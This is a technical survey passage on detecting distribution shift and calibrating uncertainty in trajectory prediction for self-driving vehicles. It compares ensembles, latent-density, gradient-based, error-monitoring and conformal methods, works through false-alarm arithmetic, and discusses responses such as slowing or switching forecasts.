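Filos and colleagues tested the method on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built in the CARLA simulator. The networks learn from a rule-based autopilot in one simulated town, then drive over hills, through roundabouts and around turns at unusual angles, none of which occur in training. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning, but the negative log-likelihood from DIM, an earlier method, was not.

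They also used the ensemble to choose safer plans. They scored each plan by the lowest rating any network gave it, then picked the plan with the highest score. The table shows the share of drives that reached their destination without an infraction.

| Test | DIM | Ensemble, worst-case rating | Ensemble, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 87% | 84% |
| Hills | 70% | 88% | 98% |
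| Roundabouts | 20% | 42% | 38% |

Most roundabout drives still failed. The ensemble can reject a plan that only some of its networks rate highly, but it cannot give the car a skill that none of them learned.

Ensembles did much worse as detectors on the Shifts dataset. Their AUROCs were about 52% and 51%, slightly below the 52.8% and 51.8% of the corresponding single networks. But Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) explain in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* that the score in these tests was the average confidence in the forecast paths, so the result is weak evidence against using disagreement between the networks as a signal.

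### Distance from the training data

Wiederer and colleagues use the predictor's internal representation to measure how far a scene lies from the training data. Their predictor, based on HiVT, first turns each road user's history and surroundings into a list of 128 numbers, $\mathbf{h}$. After training the predictor, they fit a mixture of six bell curves, $q(\mathbf{h})$, to the lists from the training scenes. The score is $-\log q(\mathbf{h})$, which is high when $\mathbf{h}$ falls where there are few training examples.

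This reached an AUROC of 56.8% on Shifts, and 59.3% when the predictor used a fixed spread around every path. The result may be modest because the network learned those 128 numbers for forecasting and may therefore discard whatever makes a new city look different.

Wiederer and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate the forecast's error from the same 128 numbers. They judged both scores by the area under the retention curve, where smaller is better. The error estimator's area was 0.232, close to the 0.190 of a perfect ranking. The novelty score's area was 0.440, compared with 0.536 for a random ranking. But the error estimator was poor at detecting shifted scenes, with an AUROC of 52.3%.

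A scene can therefore be new without being hard to forecast. The predictor's probability-weighted error was only 20% higher on the shifted scenes, so many of them were probably as easy as ordinary ones. A planner needs to know which forecasts are likely to be wrong, and a method with a low AUROC for new cities and weather may still identify them. The error estimator worked even on the shifted scenes alone, with an area of 0.272, compared with 0.617 for a random ranking. But it learned only from familiar scenes, so it may fail on stranger ones.

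Both additions together lengthened the predictor's computing time by about 5%. Running five networks instead of one would add 400%.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder compresses a road user's path into a short code and rebuilds the path from it. If it was trained only on ordinary paths, it should rebuild unusual ones poorly, so the reconstruction error can serve as a novelty score.

The error also depends on how complicated the path is, so a straight drive through an unfamiliar city is easier to reconstruct than a weaving path through a familiar car park. On Shifts, De Vita and colleagues measured an AUROC of 50.0% for this score and 49.0% for a version that fills in randomly hidden positions.

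### Forecasting the past

Their own method, in *Forecasting the Past*, starts from the idea that a forecast's loss should behave differently in an unfamiliar scene. The vehicle cannot compute the usual loss while driving because it does not yet have the true future. It does have the true past, so the method sets the network a forecasting task whose answer is already known:

1. Take a trained predictor and freeze its encoder, the part that turns a scene into a list of numbers.
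2. Split each observed history in two. In Shifts, the 25 recorded positions become an early part of 12 and a later part of 13. Interpolation stretches both to the lengths that the network expects.
3. Train a new decoder to forecast the later part from the early part and the surroundings, using ordinary scenes only. Like the original decoder, it returns several paths with probabilities and spreads.
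4. On the road, run the same task on each new history and compute the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$, the negative log-likelihood of the later part.
5. Compute how strongly this loss would react to small changes in $\mathbf{h}_L$, the numbers that enter the decoder's last layer. The length of that gradient is the score:

$$S=\big\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{h}_L}\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}\big\rVert_2$$

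The original forecasts do not change, because the method leaves the original predictor as it is.

De Vita and colleagues argue that the gradient indicates how far the network's internal representation would have to move to fit the scene. Forecasts with similar losses can have very different gradients. In one dimension, ignoring a constant, an error $e$ of 1 metre with a forecast spread $\sigma$ of 1 metre has a loss of 0.5. An error of 0.24 metres with a spread of 0.1 metres has about the same loss. But the gradient with respect to the forecast's centre is $e/\sigma^2$, which is 1 in the first case and 24 in the second. The gradient is thus far more sensitive to errors that the network made confidently.

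| Score | AUROC on Shifts |
|---|---|
| Average confidence, five networks | 50.9–52.1% |
| Reconstruction error | 50.0% |
| Loss from forecasting the past | 51.0% |
| Distance in the internal space | 56.8% |
| Gradient of the loss from forecasting the past | 71.0% |

The comparison with Wiederer and colleagues is fair because both methods use the same trained predictor. But the choice of layer matters a great deal. The AUROC fell to 60.2% with the gradient at the encoder's output and to 58.7% with the gradient for all the weights. If the researchers picked the last layer because it did best on the test scenes, the 71% AUROC is somewhat optimistic.

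To test detection of unfamiliar behaviour, De Vita and colleagues removed right turns, left turns or fast driving from the Argoverse 1 training data and treated the removed recordings as shifted. Their method's AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for fast driving, compared with 61.0%, 55.2% and 70.8% for the best of three standard outlier detectors.

These results are less reliable than the headline suggests. On Argoverse, the shifted scenes often had smaller gradients than the ordinary ones, the reverse of what the method assumes, and results varied more between runs. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly after they removed so much data. A vehicle needs a fixed rule for whether a high or a low score means danger, and that rule has to be set without labelled test scenes.

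### One second before a crash

De Vita and colleagues also tested whether the score could warn of a collision. They trained a driving policy by reinforcement learning in Highway, a simple traffic simulator, and trained the detector on 10,000 crash-free episodes. They then compared 1,000 safe episodes with 1,000 that ended in a collision, taking the score one second before impact.

| Task | Autoencoder | Isolation forest (outlier detector) | Gradient score |
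|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 99.9% | 99.1% | 99.9% |
| Roundabout | 85.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| Intersection | 64.3% | 67.9% | 96.1% |

Computing the score took 3 to 4 milliseconds, fast enough to run continuously. The AUROCs are much higher than on Shifts, probably because the task is different. Every shifted episode here is about to end in a crash, so the vehicles are likely to be close together or moving abruptly, while a car in the Shifts data from Tel Aviv may be doing nothing unusual.

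At higher speeds, a second's warning may come too late to prevent a crash. A vehicle travelling at 40 mph towards a stationary obstacle one second ahead would still hit it at about 23 mph, even if it braked immediately at 6 m/s².

### What an AUROC of 71% means on the road

An AUROC does not give the number of false alarms, but we can estimate it with an assumption about the scores. Suppose they follow normal distributions with the same spread for ordinary and shifted scenes, and that the averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

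$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 71% corresponds to $d=0.78$. If the threshold allows alarms in 5% of ordinary scenes, it lies 1.645 standard deviations above their average, and the detector catches $1-\Phi(1.645-0.78)$, or 19%, of the shifted scenes.

Now suppose that 1 scene in 100 is shifted. The table applies the same threshold to 10,000 scenes.

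| AUROC | Caught, out of 100 shifted scenes | False alarms, out of 9,900 ordinary scenes | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56.8% | 8 | 495 | 2% |
| 71% | 19 | 495 | 4% |
| 90% | 57 | 495 | 10% |
| 96% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Ten thousand ten-second scenes make up about 28 hours of driving, so at 71% the alarm would go off about 18 times an hour and be right less than once an hour. Lowering the threshold to catch 95% of the shifted scenes would also set it off in 81% of the ordinary ones. The Shifts test set hides this problem because 27% of its scenes are shifted, so about 59% of the alarms would be true.

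A lasting shift, such as a new city or a snowstorm, is easier to detect because it affects every scene, so the vehicle can average its scores. If the scores of 20 scenes were independent, averaging them would increase the gap $d$ by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, and the AUROC would be about 99%. Scores from the same street are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. A vehicle does not need a detector to recognise a new city, because its position on the map is enough.

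### Shifts that leave no trace in the input

All the scores so far depend only on what the vehicle has observed up to the moment of the forecast. They can respond to a covariate shift, but a purely conditional shift does not change the scenes, so the distribution of scores stays the same. The AUROC is then 50% no matter how good the detector is.

| Shift | Sign in the input | Earliest possible alarm |
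|---|---|---|
| Person in a motorway lane | Position on the map | As soon as the sensors detect the person |
| Unfamiliar road layout | Shape of the lanes | Before the first forecast there |
| Snow | Slower or noisier tracks, or a weather input | After a few seconds or minutes |
| Drivers who accept smaller gaps | None in a single scene | After many wrong forecasts |
| Driver about to run a red light | None until braking is overdue | When the driver fails to brake |

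In practice the boundary is less sharp, because drivers with different habits gradually produce different scenes, for example by leaving shorter gaps in a queue, and these differences do appear in the input. A sudden violation changes nothing in the input beforehand, so in the earlier red-light example, no detector could tell the two drivers apart by their tracks until one of them failed to brake.

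### Comparing forecasts with what happened

A vehicle can detect some of these shifts afterwards by comparing its forecasts with the paths people took, though one bad forecast is weak evidence of a shift. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that prediction errors often fall into a low or a high group, depending on the driving context. A detector that ignored this would raise false alarms at busy junctions.

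In a later method, Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, collect the errors in blocks. They pair each error with the one before it, so that a change in how often the errors switch between low and high also counts. For each block $k$, they measure the distance $D_k$ between the distribution of these pairs and the one from familiar driving. They then keep a running sum:

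$$W_k=\max\{0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta\}$$

The offset $\zeta$ is roughly the distance of an ordinary block, so ordinary variation mostly cancels out. With an offset of 0.05, a single block at a distance of 0.15 adds 0.10 to the sum, and the next few ordinary blocks can bring it down again. Three blocks in a row at 0.15 raise the sum from zero to 0.30, which would pass an alarm threshold of 0.25.

The AUROC was 93% on motorway recordings, 89% on nuScenes and 84% on dense traffic in Beijing. With a threshold that caught 95% of the shifted cases, the false alarm rates were 24%, 31% and 39%. These AUROCs are not comparable with the 71% on Shifts, because Guo and Su created their shifts by moving recorded positions by up to a metre. This raised the predictor's average error by 148%, and large errors make shifts easier to detect for a method that monitors errors.

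The method's drawback is its delay in raising an alarm, which in one comparison was about 17 time steps, or 1.7 seconds at ten steps per second and more than eight seconds at two. The published algorithm checks only once every 50 errors, so this figure presumably comes from overlapping blocks. The average error of a three-second forecast also can't be calculated until three seconds after the forecast is made.

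Such a monitor could work on the street with the bus stop, where 5% of the pedestrians on the kerb cross instead of the forecast 0.1%. On average, two of the first 40 pedestrians would cross. If the forecast were right, the chance of two or more crossings among 40 pedestrians would be less than 1 in 1,000, so two crossings would be strong evidence of a shift. But the vehicle would still be using the wrong forecast when it met those two pedestrians. Pooling forecast errors across a fleet could protect the vehicles that arrive later.

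### Safety margins with a guarantee

Conformal prediction does not raise an alarm. It puts a margin around each forecast and guarantees how often the true path will fall inside it. Huang, He and Miao, in *CUQDS*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Set aside $n$ recordings that the predictor has not trained on.
2. For each one, compute a score such as $|y-f(x)|/\sigma(x)$, the error divided by the spread that the predictor gave.
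3. Choose an acceptable miss rate $\alpha$, sort the scores, and take the one at position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. Call it $q$.
4. Around every new forecast, draw a margin of $q\,\sigma(x)$ on each side.

With 99 recordings and a miss rate of 10%, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If these 99 scores and the score of a new scene are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the new score has the same chance of taking any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and so inside the margin. This holds even if the predictor is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve.

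A shift breaks the argument because the new score is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If normally distributed errors double in size while the stated spread stays the same, a 90% margin contains only 59% of the true values. The margin calibrated on straight driving in nuScenes failed on turning vehicles for the same reason.

The guarantee also holds only on average across scenes. A margin could contain 94.7% of the true paths in the easiest 95% of scenes and none in the remaining 5%, and still reach 90% overall.

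Adaptive versions keep correcting the margin. In CUQDS, the predictor compares each forecast with the true path once it has arrived and updates the multiplier:

$$q_t=q_{t-1}+\eta\,(\bar{E}-\alpha)$$

Here $\bar{E}$ is the share of misses so far and $\eta$ sets the step size. If 25% of the paths have fallen outside the margin instead of 10%, a step size of 2 increases the multiplier by 0.3. The spread $\sigma(x)$ comes from a Gaussian process.

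Huang and colleagues aimed for 90% coverage on Argoverse 1. With LaneGCN as the predictor, margins with a fixed multiplier covered 40.2% of the true paths. Updating the multiplier raised this to 74.6%, which closed about two thirds of the gap to the target. With HiVT as the predictor, the updated margins covered 83.2%.

The fixed margin did surprisingly poorly, given that the test data were Argoverse's own validation set, which is hardly a severe shift. The uncalibrated spread did better, at 49.7%, so part of the failure may come from how the researchers fitted the spread or the multiplier. The experiment shows that updating helps, but it is weak evidence about performance in a new country or a snowstorm.

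Updating also requires the true path, so each correction arrives only after the forecast period has passed. Updating can guarantee the right miss rate only in the long run, so a vehicle could meet that target with margins that are too wide on an empty road and too narrow at the next busy junction.

### What the vehicle can do after an alarm

The least demanding response is to slow down, which gives the vehicle more time to correct a wrong forecast, whatever caused it. Dropping from 40 to 25 mph for ten seconds, with gentle changes of speed, adds about 5 seconds to the trip, so 18 alarms an hour would add about a minute and a half. With delays this short, even a detector whose alarms are mostly false could be worth having. But the braking has to be gentle, because hard braking for no visible reason contributed to the rear-end collisions with Zoox vehicles.

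Another option is to replace the neural predictor's forecast with a simpler one. In *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024), the simpler forecast assumes that each vehicle keeps its current velocity. A second network, the router, scores both forecasts and passes on the one with the higher score. The router learns from the predictor's whole training run, including the early stages when the predictor was poor and the simple rule often beat it. The table shows minADE when MTR, the neural predictor, is tested on a dataset it was not trained on.

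| Forecast used | Trained on Waymo, tested on Argoverse | Trained on Argoverse, tested on Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| MTR only | 6.85 m | 5.03 m |
| Constant velocity only | 3.27 m | 6.57 m |
| Switch when three MTR networks disagree | 4.19 m | 6.15 m |
| Switch by learned router | 3.05 m | 4.41 m |
| MTR trained on the test dataset | 0.41 m | 0.75 m |

The learned router beat both individual forecasts in each direction, while switching based on disagreement never beat the better of the two. On familiar data, the router made forecasts slightly worse. MTR's errors on the unfamiliar dataset were 7 to 17 times those of a locally trained version, whereas errors in Yao's aligned datasets rose by at most 95%. Some mismatch between the recordings probably made MTR look unusually bad here and the simple rule unusually good.

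Switching after a false alarm can also add a lot of error. On Argoverse, replacing a good MTR forecast with constant velocity adds 2.86 metres of error, while replacing a bad one removes 3.59. If those averages apply, switching reduces the overall error only when at least 44% of alarms are true, far above the 4% in the earlier example. Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their router evaluates the forecasts themselves, not just whether the scene is new. A planner could also prepare for both forecasts at once, which would make it more cautious but would not discard the better one.

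Filos and colleagues suggest asking a human driver to take over, or defaulting to a safe policy. In their adaptive version, the networks learn from what the expert does after each request, and the success rate on the hardest CARNOVEL tasks rose with the number of demonstrations. Such learning can overwrite older skills. In their tests, the simulator's autopilot served as the expert and could respond immediately. A person needs time to understand the scene, and a robotaxi has nobody at the wheel to take over.

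Stopping protects people in front of the vehicle but can endanger those behind it, particularly on a motorway, and a vehicle that stops in its lane blocks traffic until it can continue. With the detector in the example, the vehicle would stop about every three minutes, almost always unnecessarily. Stopping is easier to justify when the scores stay high for several minutes, as they might in a snowstorm, because the vehicle then has time to look for a place to stop off the road.
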